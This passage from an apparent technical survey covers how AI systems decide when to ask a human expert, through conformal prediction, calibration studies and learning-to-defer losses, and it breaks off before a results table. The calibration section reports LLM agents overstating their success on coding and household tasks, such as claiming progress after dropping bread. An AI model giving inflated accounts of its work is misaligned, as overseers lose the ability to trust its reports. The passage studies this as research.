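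To find out how much better an asking policy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels with the expert available, which a real designer could not do. One policy took the screen as input, and the other took only the agent's internal representation. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

The policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation didn't include the coin. The evidence is indirect, but a policy rewarded for reaching the coin had an incentive to use information about it if that information was easy to extract. During training, the agent could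 succeed by going right without seeing the coin. If its representation leaves the coin out, no threshold applied to it can detect that the coin has moved.

### Twenty-three methods in nineteen environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison using a benchmark called YRC-Bench, which covers three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether a novice or an expert acts, and each expert step carries a penalty. The penalty ranges from zero to roughly the reward the expert earns per step, at which point handing over the whole task earns about zero. A method's score combines its results across this range.

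Choosing a threshold before deployment is hard because the designer has only the novice and the training tasks, which the novice has already mastered and never needs help with. Danesh and colleagues simulate deployment by training a weakened novice on only a few tasks and using the real novice as the expert. The full set of training tasks then serves as the unfamiliar environment, and the designer picks the threshold that works best there.

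The rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do after deployment. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weakened novice, so the results probably overstate how well the technique works. In 14 of the 19 remaining environments, methods tuned this way collectively beat the fixed rules of always asking, never asking and tossing a coin.

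The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals from the novice's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained an oracle, a coordination policy that learned on the test tasks with the real expert. Most methods fell well short of it in the games and robot tasks. Choosing thresholds by their true test scores instead of by rehearsal made little difference, except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the candidate policies with ones learned on the test tasks improved results greatly in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single number is too simple a rule. But the replacement policies had also trained on the test tasks,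 so the gains can't all come from using a richer rule.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did best when it could see the environment directly. As in CoinRun, the novice's internal state was a poor indicator of when it needed help.

### From confidence to a guarantee

A threshold chosen through trial runs gives no guarantee about how often the system will fail. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee by testing the signal on cases with known answers. KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, applies this method to robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

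Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The system then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question about which is correct, and scores each option by the probability the model gives its letter. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks a person.

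To set the threshold, the designer collects scenarios and labels the right option in each. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right option these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

If the acceptable failure rate is ε and there are N scenarios, the threshold is the kth highest of these values, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For N = 9 and ε = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the user meant. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.80, no other option can reach 0.30, so the robot acts.

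The guarantee is that the set of remaining options, C(x), contains the right option y with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other nine, its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten probabilities. The robot drops the right option only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. A target of 95% would require the tenth highest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the designer would need at least 19 scenarios instead of nine.

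This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the model is often confident in wrong answers, the right options in the calibration set get low scores, the threshold falls, and the robot asks more often. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it was right 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the robot also reached 87% but needed help in 86% of cases.

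For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. It asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

### What breaks the guarantee

The counting argument fails if new scenarios come from a different source than the calibration scenarios. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another, however many questions it asks. Conformal prediction assumes that deployment resembles calibration, so it can't replace the mentor algorithms' test for unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that this assumption is less plausible when an agent takes many steps, since its earlier actions affect what it faces later.

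The guarantee is also an average over scenarios. A robot that succeeds in all 80 easy cases but only 5 of 20 hard ones meets a target of 85%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration scenarios and a target of 80%, a designer has about a 7% chance of drawing a set whose threshold gives a success rate below 60%. KnowNo uses 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets a designer might draw.

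The person must also answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Yuan and colleagues address the last of these problems by having the robot predict and describe the outcomes of its possible movements, and adding "none of the above" to the list. If several options remain, the robot asks a clarifying question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and show it what to do. The model's raw probabilities were so overconfident that conformal prediction produced large sets, which led to needless questions. For example, when a user asked for a block to be put in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", a model might favour the right-hand hole simply because all the proposed movements led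 there. Prompting the model to first list what the user might mean, including that the user is left-handed, produced smaller sets while still reaching the 85% target. On this block task, human effort was 5% of steps, compared with 26% for a method that asks for help when an ensemble's predictions disagree.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces questions differently, by training the planner to produce smaller sets. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on failures of the whole task, including failed movements. They run each candidate threshold on a set of test tasks and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 20%, for example, the chance of 10 or fewer failures in 100 tasks would be about 0.6%, so a count of 10 is good evidence that the true rate is lower. They correct for testing many thresholds, then choose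 the one that leads to the fewest questions among those that pass.

Their signal comes from a small model trained to predict how far the robot's next movement will be from the expert's. They compared it with other signals on simulated tasks, using another trained program as the expert:

| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Steps on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
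| Scene looks unlike stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| High entropy over actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| High predicted error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Predicted error did best and required fewer questions than visual distance or entropy. It learns from the expert's actions, an advantage that the signals in the CoinRun study didn't have. Across three robot models and four groups of tasks, the system met its target in 11 of 12 cases and missed the other by 1.1 percentage points.

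The robot also stores the expert's corrections and consults them later. This changes its behaviour, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, and Liu and colleagues recalibrate on fresh tasks after every update. The agents in the mentor theory can learn from each answer without recalibration, because the proofs about them already account for the learning.

### How well calibrated language models are

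Language models' stated confidence is often good on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

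If a system acts whenever its confidence passes a threshold, its calibration at high confidence matters most. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models overestimated their accuracy on proof problems when they were most confident. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of only 0.008 between confidence and accuracy at its highest confidence level. In Sánchez's document questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it received only the relevant documents, and slightly overconfident when it had to pick them out from others. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so these figures may overstate the overconfidence.

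The gap is much larger when a model has to judge a long task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then review the results. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as they worked, but GPT's fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted good and bad work about equally.

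Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT, however, it lowered confidence in both correct and incorrect work, and rescaling the original estimates gave better calibration. Rescaling doesn't help distinguish correct work from incorrect work. GPT's reviewer gave a successful task a higher score than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

More recent models have similar problems in physical tasks. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks in which some actions failed without an error message. Late in a task, all eight overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one case, the simulator made an agent drop a piece of bread. The bread was visible on the floor, but because the agent's hand was empty, it reported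 with 88% confidence that it had made progress in eating the bread.

All eight models were still generally more confident in correct judgments than in incorrect ones, so their confidence carried some information. Rescaling improved calibration for every model and every type of judgment. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of what its last action had changed, the average error after rescaling was only 0.03%, but the rescaled confidence was nearly the same for every judgment, so it could hardly help the agent decide when to ask.

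## Training a classifier to pass cases to a human

The signals described so far measure only the model, but whether to defer also depends on how well the expert would do on the same case. A designer can learn this from past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. Learning-to-defer methods use these cases to train a classifier and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer each case.

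### The deferral loss

Madras and colleagues trained their model to reduce the loss of the whole system. On each case, this is the model's loss if the model answers and the expert's loss if the model passes. Mozannar and Sontag extended the idea from two classes to any number and counted errors directly. Write h(x) for the classifier's answer to input x, y for the right answer and m for the expert's answer, and let r(x) be 1 if the rejector defers and 0 if it doesn't. The deferral loss is the average over all cases of

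(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The best rule is the cost rule from the start of the report, applied to one input at a time. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely answer given x, and q(x) the probability that the expert is right given x. Keeping the case leads to an error with probability 1 − p(x), and deferring it leads to an error with probability 1 − q(x). The system should therefore defer when q(x) is greater than p(x). If consulting the expert carries a fee, q(x) must exceed p(x) by at least that fee. Unlike in the earlier version of the rule, the system has to learn q(x) from data.

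If the expert has information that isn't in the model's input x, q(x) is the expert's average accuracy over all cases with the same x.

### Why low confidence is the wrong criterion

Suppose a model is right about 60% of rashes and 80% of fractures, while a doctor is right about 55% of rashes and 95% of fractures. On 100 cases of each, the model alone gets 140 right. The model is more confident about fractures, so a rule that defers its least confident cases sends the rashes to the doctor first. Deferring only the rashes lowers the total to 135, and deferring everything raises it to 150. Deferring only the fractures is best, at 155, but no confidence threshold can produce that policy.

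The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. Because data on real decisions were hard to obtain, Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some strongly biased, and some unreliable on particular groups. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the decision-maker was flawed.

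A designer could also train the classifier in the usual way, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and use whichever of the classifier and the expert is estimated more likely to be correct. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier never adapts to the expert. In their example, the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A classifier trained alone is fit to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Fitting it only to the smaller group would work better, since the expert can handle the larger one.

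### Deferral as an extra class

The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly. A small change to a network's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the error count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters. Madras and colleagues replaced the rejector's yes-or-no decision with a probability of deferring, which varies smoothly, but Mozannar and Sontag point out that the resulting loss isn't consistent.

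Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. A network for K classes produces K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on each case is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(defer),

where s(y) is the share of the right class and s(defer) is the share of the "defer" class. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and it falls as the right class gets a larger share. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as "defer" gets a larger share.

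To find the minimum, take the average loss over all cases with the same input x. Class k is right with probability P(k | x) and the expert is right with probability q, so the average is

−Σ P(k | x) · log s(k) − q · log s(defer).

A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The class probabilities add up to 1, so all the weights add up to 1 + q, and the optimal shares are

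s(k) = P(k | x) / (1 + q) and s(defer) = q / (1 + q).

Since the denominators are the same, "defer" has the largest share exactly when q is greater than the probability of the most likely class. Choosing the option with the largest share therefore matches the best rule.

For example, suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right with probability 0.7. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.7, gives shares of about 0.35 and 0.24 for the classes and 0.41 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the system passes the case to the expert, and the chance of an error falls from 40% to 30%. If the expert were right only half the time, the shares would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the classifier would answer.

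### Reading the expert's accuracy from the scores

Rearranging the formula for s(defer) gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy:

q = s(defer) / (1 − s(defer)).

In the example, 0.41 / 0.59 gives back 0.7. The "defer" share should be at most 0.5, the value for a perfect expert, but a real network can produce a higher one. If the shares came out as 0.27, 0.18 and 0.55, the system would still correctly defer, but it would estimate the expert's accuracy at 122%.

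Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. Using the "defer" share itself as the estimate doesn't help, since in the example it would be 0.41 instead of 0.7.

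Their remedy is a one-vs-all loss, which turns each output into a separate yes-or-no question. The network estimates the probability that each class is correct and, with a further output, the probability that the expert is right. In the example, the optimal outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. The system still picks the highest output, and no estimate can exceed 1. The drawback is that the class probabilities may no longer add up to 1. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the softmax version after capping its estimates at 1.

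Better estimates matter when the decision depends on more than which option ranks first. If consulting the expert in the example carried a penalty of 0.15 of an error, the classifier should keep the case, because 0.70 − 0.15 is less than 0.60, but a system that estimated the expert's accuracy at 1 would defer.

### What consistency promises

The softmax and one-vs-all losses are both Bayes-consistent, which is what researchers in this area usually mean by "consistent". Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define the property for a sequence of predictors chosen from all possible functions. If the predictors' average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, their deferral loss must too.

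This guarantee applies only in the limit where the model can represent any function, training finds the minimum, and the loss is an average over the whole population instead of a finite sample. It doesn't establish how many cases training needs or how accurate the system will be. The lowest possible deferral loss may still be high if the inputs are uninformative and the expert is poor. The guarantee also covers only the expert whose answers are in the training data, so it no longer applies if a different person takes over or the same person gets tired.

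The assumption of unlimited flexibility matters most. A screening system might have a classifier that must give everyone the same answer and a rejector that can tell adults from children. Suppose the patients are 60 adults, all ill, and 40 children, all healthy, and the doctor is always right about adults but only half the time about children. The system would make no errors if the classifier always answered "healthy" and the rejector deferred every adult to the doctor.

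Minimising Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives a different result because its first term covers every case, including those the system will defer. The classifier therefore favours "ill" over "healthy" by 60 to 40. For adults, the shares are 0.30 for "ill", 0.20 for "healthy" and 0.50 for "defer", so the system rightly defers them. For children, they are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so it declares all 40 healthy children ill. The system makes 40 errors when it could have made none, even though the loss is consistent and training has found its minimum.

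### Losses for limited models

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed the same failure with linear models, which split the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions. In their synthetic data, at least one pair of linear classifier and linear rejector made no errors, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair.

They also proved that training a linear classifier and a linear rejector together is computationally hard. Even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier is easy to find if one exists. The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the classifier predicts "yes" and the rejector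 does not defer, which is the overlap of two linear regions. Learning such an overlap was already known to be hard.

For moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues use integer programming, an exact but slow search method, to find the linear classifier and deferral rule that together perform best on the training data. This method also lets the designer cap the share of cases deferred or require equal error rates across demographic groups. For larger problems, they propose a surrogate loss that is realizable-consistent, meaning that if some pair in the model class makes no errors, minimising the surrogate within that class finds such a pair.

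They left open whether a surrogate could be Bayes-consistent as well. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that one can. They describe a family of such losses, which for a single expert includes

−log s(y) if the expert was wrong, and

−log (s(y) + s(defer)) if the expert was right.

When the expert is right, this loss can reach zero through the right class, "defer" or any mixture of the two. A wrong answer from the classifier therefore adds nothing to the loss when the system confidently passes the case to an expert who gets it right. In the screening example, the loss approaches zero as the classifier moves towards predicting "healthy" and the rejector towards deferring adults, a combination that makes no errors.

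Unlike Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which is convex in the scores, this loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck before reaching the minimum. Some drawback of this kind is expected, because a loss that was easy to minimise and always led to a perfect linear pair would contradict the hardness result.

A third guarantee, an H-consistency bound, applies within a given model class and limits the excess deferral loss even before training reaches the minimum. It implies Bayes-consistency but not realizable consistency, because its correction term may stay above zero even when a perfect pair exists. Mao and colleagues prove all three guarantees for one loss that works with several experts. This loss replaces the logarithm with a linear function, which turned out to be a serious weakness in practice.

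### Why more experts can make a system worse

With several experts, the rejector also has to choose whom to ask. The best rule compares the classifier with the expert most likely to be right on the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss by adding a "defer" output for each expert, and proves that both losses remain consistent.

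In the softmax version, the denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. If the earlier example had ten experts, each right with a probability of 0.7, the denominator would be 8. The two classes would get shares of 0.075 and 0.05, and each expert would get 0.0875. The order is still correct, but the gap between the classes has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.025, so the network can more easily confuse them. An error in one expert's share also distorts the accuracy estimates for the others. If the network gave one expert 0.03 too much and the classes 0.03 too little in total, its accuracy estimate for each of the other nine experts would rise from 0.70 to 0.92.

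*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that the shrinking gap raises the error rate. Adding experts can't harm an ideal system, which can always ignore them. But on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% as the number of simulated dog-breed specialists grew from 4 to 20. With one-vs-all training, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

Even with a single expert, a consultation fee can blur the distinction between right and wrong classes by giving weight to the wrong ones. In Mozannar and Sontag's general method, each option's weight is the highest cost of any option minus its own. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, deferring to an expert who is wrong costs 1.1. The right class then gets a weight of 1.1, while the 99 wrong classes get 0.1 each, or 9.9 in total.

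Liu and colleagues' solution is to reward only one expert per case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. However many experts there are, their combined weight can't exceed 1. The error rates below are for the softmax version:

| Dataset | Experts | Rewarding every correct expert | Rewarding one correct expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 simulated | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 simulated | 48.0% | 41.3% |
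| MiceBone | 2 human | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MiceBone | 8 human | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang | 2 human | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Chaoyang | 8 human | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The new loss did at least as well in almost every comparison, though on Chaoyang the error rate still rose as experts were added. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent if the most accurate expert on each case also adds the most to the chance that someone in the group is right.

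### Separate estimates for the classifier and each expert

Rewarding a single expert creates a problem that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) calls starvation. When two experts are both right, training raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the other's. A small early lead can become permanent, and a specialist who is rarely needed may never be chosen. In a synthetic test, on cases where the specialist and other experts were all correct, a system trained with Liu and colleagues' loss chose the specialist with probability 0, compared with 0.994 for one trained with Montreuil and colleagues' loss.

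Their loss trains the model to estimate the class probabilities separately from each expert's probability of being right. The class probabilities come from an ordinary softmax and add up to 1, while each expert has its own output. The system compares the highest class probability with the highest expert probability. Training averages the experts' loss terms, so adding identical copies of the experts doesn't give them more weight relative to the classifier.

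Montreuil and colleagues also prove how closely the deferral loss follows the surrogate. If each expert's term has a weight of at least 1, then

excess deferral loss ≤ √2 · √(excess surrogate loss).

Here "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. The bound guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the best only if the surrogate loss is within 0.00005 of its minimum. The bound refers to population averages and the best possible function, so a designer with a finite dataset can't directly check whether a system meets it.

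They compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, and on CIFAR-10H, which adds recorded answers from human annotators. The table gives the share of test images that the whole system got right:

| Training loss | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 5 human answers | 20 human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (classifier alone) | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Softmax with a "defer" class per expert | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
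| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 85.8% | 85.9% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Mao and colleagues (linear) | 70.3% | 70.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Montreuil and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

With simulated experts, the choice of loss changed results by more than 20 percentage points, and only the separate estimates beat the classifier alone. With human answers, the methods were within two points of each other, partly because the human experiments kept most of the network fixed, so a bad loss could do less damage to the classifier.

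The linear loss came last in every column despite having the strongest set of guarantees. Its corrective signal is proportional to S(1 − S), where S is the combined share of the right class and the correct experts. When the network is badly wrong, S is near zero and so is the signal. In the experiment with 20 human answers, the classifier was right on only 8% of images, so nearly all of the system's 94.6% accuracy came from the annotators. This suggests most of the improvement over the classifier alone came from having people answer, and relatively little from choosing the right cases to send them.

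Even the best loss in the table doesn't guarantee that deferral helps. On a forest-cover prediction task with five trained models as the experts, Montreuil and colleagues' classifier was right 94.1% of the time on its own, but the system with deferral was right 93.4%.

Their method is close to the one that Mozannar and Sontag criticised in 2020, because the classifier's loss does not depend on what the expert knows. In the screening example, it would also predict "ill" and make 40 errors. Mozannar and Sontag expected adapting the classifier to the expert to matter most when data or model capacity is limited, and the networks in these benchmarks are flexible. A designer with a small linear model has more reason to choose a realizable-consistent loss.

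### Adding deferral to a finished model

Retraining a large model just to add a deferral option can be too expensive. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged and train only the rejector. The simplest ones defer when the model's confidence is low. They have the drawbacks described above and do particularly badly when experts are specialised or the data have changed since training.

With Montreuil and colleagues' loss, a designer can train the classifier first and the expert estimates later without changing the loss's goal. This works if the two come from separate networks, because their losses then share no parameters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the order of training changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training both on a shared network added about 0.4 points, and an earlier two-stage method scored about 4 to 5 points lower.

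Soen and colleagues compare the model and the expert by reweighting the data in two ways, one that favours cases the model handles well and one that favours cases the expert handles well. In the simplest version, each case's weight is exp(−expected loss), up to a constant factor. If the model has a 40% chance of error and the expert 30%, the weights are 0.67 and 0.74, and the model's weight divided by the expert's is 0.90. This ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so deferring whenever the ratio is below a threshold reproduces the best rule. A trained network estimates the ratio for new cases, and the designer can change how often the system defers by moving the threshold, without retraining. In their experiments, the approach was competitive with the usual alternatives and was more robust when they corrupted the data in various ways.

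### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information they have. Extra transaction records might greatly help one fraud investigator and not help another at all. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) trains a system to choose both the expert and the information to buy for them. For each expert, the best rule finds the choice of information with the lowest total of expected errors and fees. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

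A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, but it isn't consistent. Suppose one expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another costs 0.20 either way. The system should pick the first expert and buy no information. With exponential losses, however, the surrogate compares experts by twice the square root of the product of their two costs, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's high cost with extra information counts against it even though that option should not be used.

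### When the expert's answers are missing

Most of these methods need both the right answer and every expert's answer for each training case, which is expensive when the experts are people. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. A system trained this way learns how accurate a typical person is, but the person it later defers to may be more or less accurate.

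If some outcomes are missing at random, with known probabilities, a designer can give more weight to the recorded ones. For example, if half are missing, each recorded outcome counts double. This gives the right estimate on average but adds noise. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues calculate how much noise it adds for a standard surrogate loss when the missing outcomes are how well experts would have done with information that nobody bought. Suppose an option never leads to an error and always costs 0.2 in fees. If the loss assumes a maximum cost of 2 and half of 100 outcomes are missing, the estimated cost has a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the cost itself, even though every recorded outcome is the same.

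Their alternative uses one expert whose result is always recorded as a reference. For example, the reference expert might be wrong on 20% of cases, and an option might fail on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong. The option's overall failure rate would then be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Cases with missing outcomes still improve the estimate of how often the reference expert is wrong.

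Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, describe a system that chooses among several trained classifiers of different cost, with no human expert. It predicts how well the classifiers would do on many unlabelled cases, where even the right answer is missing, then uses the few labelled cases to correct the bias in those predictions. It identifies the best classifier for an input with high probability when the remaining uncertainty is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best choices.

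Reweighting cannot correct selective feedback, because if the system never passes a type of case to the expert, there are no expert answers for that type to reweight.

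## Learning when to defer while the system is in use

Offline training learns a deferral rule from stored cases and then leaves it unchanged. A system that keeps learning while in use can collect the expert answers it lacks, but only by deferring, and every deferral takes a reviewer's time. When reviewers are busy, the case joins a queue and the expert's answer arrives late. The choice of whether to defer therefore determines who answers the case and what the system can learn from it, and it affects how long later cases wait.

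### A threshold that moves with the backlog

In the main experiments of Saketos and colleagues, a language model answers each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer, and the number of attempts that gave it determines the confidence level. There are 21 levels, including one for questions on which no attempt gives a usable answer. The deferral rule uses only the level, not the question, to decide whether to return the answer or send the question to a queue for expert review. The queue holds at most eight questions, and in each round the experts finish one review with a probability of 0.35. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

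Deferring costs more than the review fee, because it also makes the queue one question longer. Write M for the fee plus the expected increase in all future costs, E for the cost of an error and h for the model's accuracy at the question's confidence level. The best policy defers when

h < 1 − M/E.

This is the earlier cost rule with a perfect reviewer and a penalty for deferring that depends on the backlog. A computer can find M for every round and queue length by working backwards from the end of the run. In the last round, the threshold is 0.69 if the queue is empty, 0.44 if three questions are waiting and 0.09 if seven are. A model that is right half the time at some level should defer the question if the queue is empty, but answer it if three others are waiting. The thresholds are lower earlier in the run, because a longer queue can also delay questions deferred later.

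### The KL-PBD algorithm

The system doesn't know h, and it receives a label only when an expert finishes a review. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, handles this by acting on a pessimistic estimate. In each round, it does the following:

1. It adds newly finished reviews to its record of how often the model was right at each level.
2. For each level, it computes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the record.
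3. It treats these low values as the true accuracies and works out the threshold for the current queue.
4. It defers the new question if the value for its level is below the threshold.

Suppose experts have reviewed N questions at some level and found a share ĥ of the answers correct. The lowest plausible accuracy is the smallest q that satisfies

N · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as q moves away from the observed share. In a run of T = 100,000 questions, five correct answers out of five give a value of 6%, while 50 out of 50 give 76%.

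A plug-in estimate, which is the observed share, would be 100% after those five reviews. The system would then stop deferring and never get the labels that could correct the estimate, as in the earlier example of a model that is right 70% of the time. If reviews are immediate, the threshold is 0.75, and KL-PBD would need 49 flawless reviews before it stopped deferring.

In the experiments, the plug-in version's results depended heavily on this kind of luck. On one set of mathematics questions, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and the runs that deferred less generally had higher regret.

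Pessimism can also make KL-PBD defer too little. If it underestimates the model's accuracy, it predicts more deferrals later, so it assigns a higher value to a place in the queue. It may then fail to defer a question that the best policy would defer. Saketos and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in their proof.

### How fast regret grows

The benchmark is the best policy that knows the model's accuracy at every level and faces the same queue, fees and waiting costs. Regret therefore measures only the extra loss from having to learn that accuracy.

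The simplest case is again immediate review. Suppose the model's accuracy at some level is δ above the threshold, so the system should answer these questions itself. KL-PBD needs about (log T + log log T)/(2δ²) reviews to establish this. Each unnecessary review costs δ, so the level adds about (log T + log log T)/(2δ) to regret. In the full model with a queue, if every accuracy is at least γ away from every threshold it doesn't exactly equal, total regret for K levels is at most of order

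K · log T / γ.

When the gap is tiny, the system may never collect enough reviews to choose correctly, but each wrong choice adds almost nothing to regret. Regret is highest when the gap is of intermediate size. In a simulation with 10 levels and 200,000 questions, regret was 250 with a gap of 0.0025, 1,596 with a gap of 0.019 and 235 with a gap of 0.15. Whatever the gaps, regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The queue's capacity affects only the constants and the logarithmic terms, so late labels don't change these rates.

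Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem must still have regret that grows at least as fast as log T on problems where the model is accurate enough at some level to answer alone. This is because the system can confirm that accuracy only by requesting reviews it doesn't need. Smaller gaps require more of these reviews, as in the upper bound. In the worst case, with questions spread evenly over the levels, every algorithm has regret of order √(KT).

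### Mathematics and medical questions

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical entrance examinations). They drew 100,000 questions at random from each set and averaged the regret over 100 runs. One unit of regret is the cost of one wrong answer:

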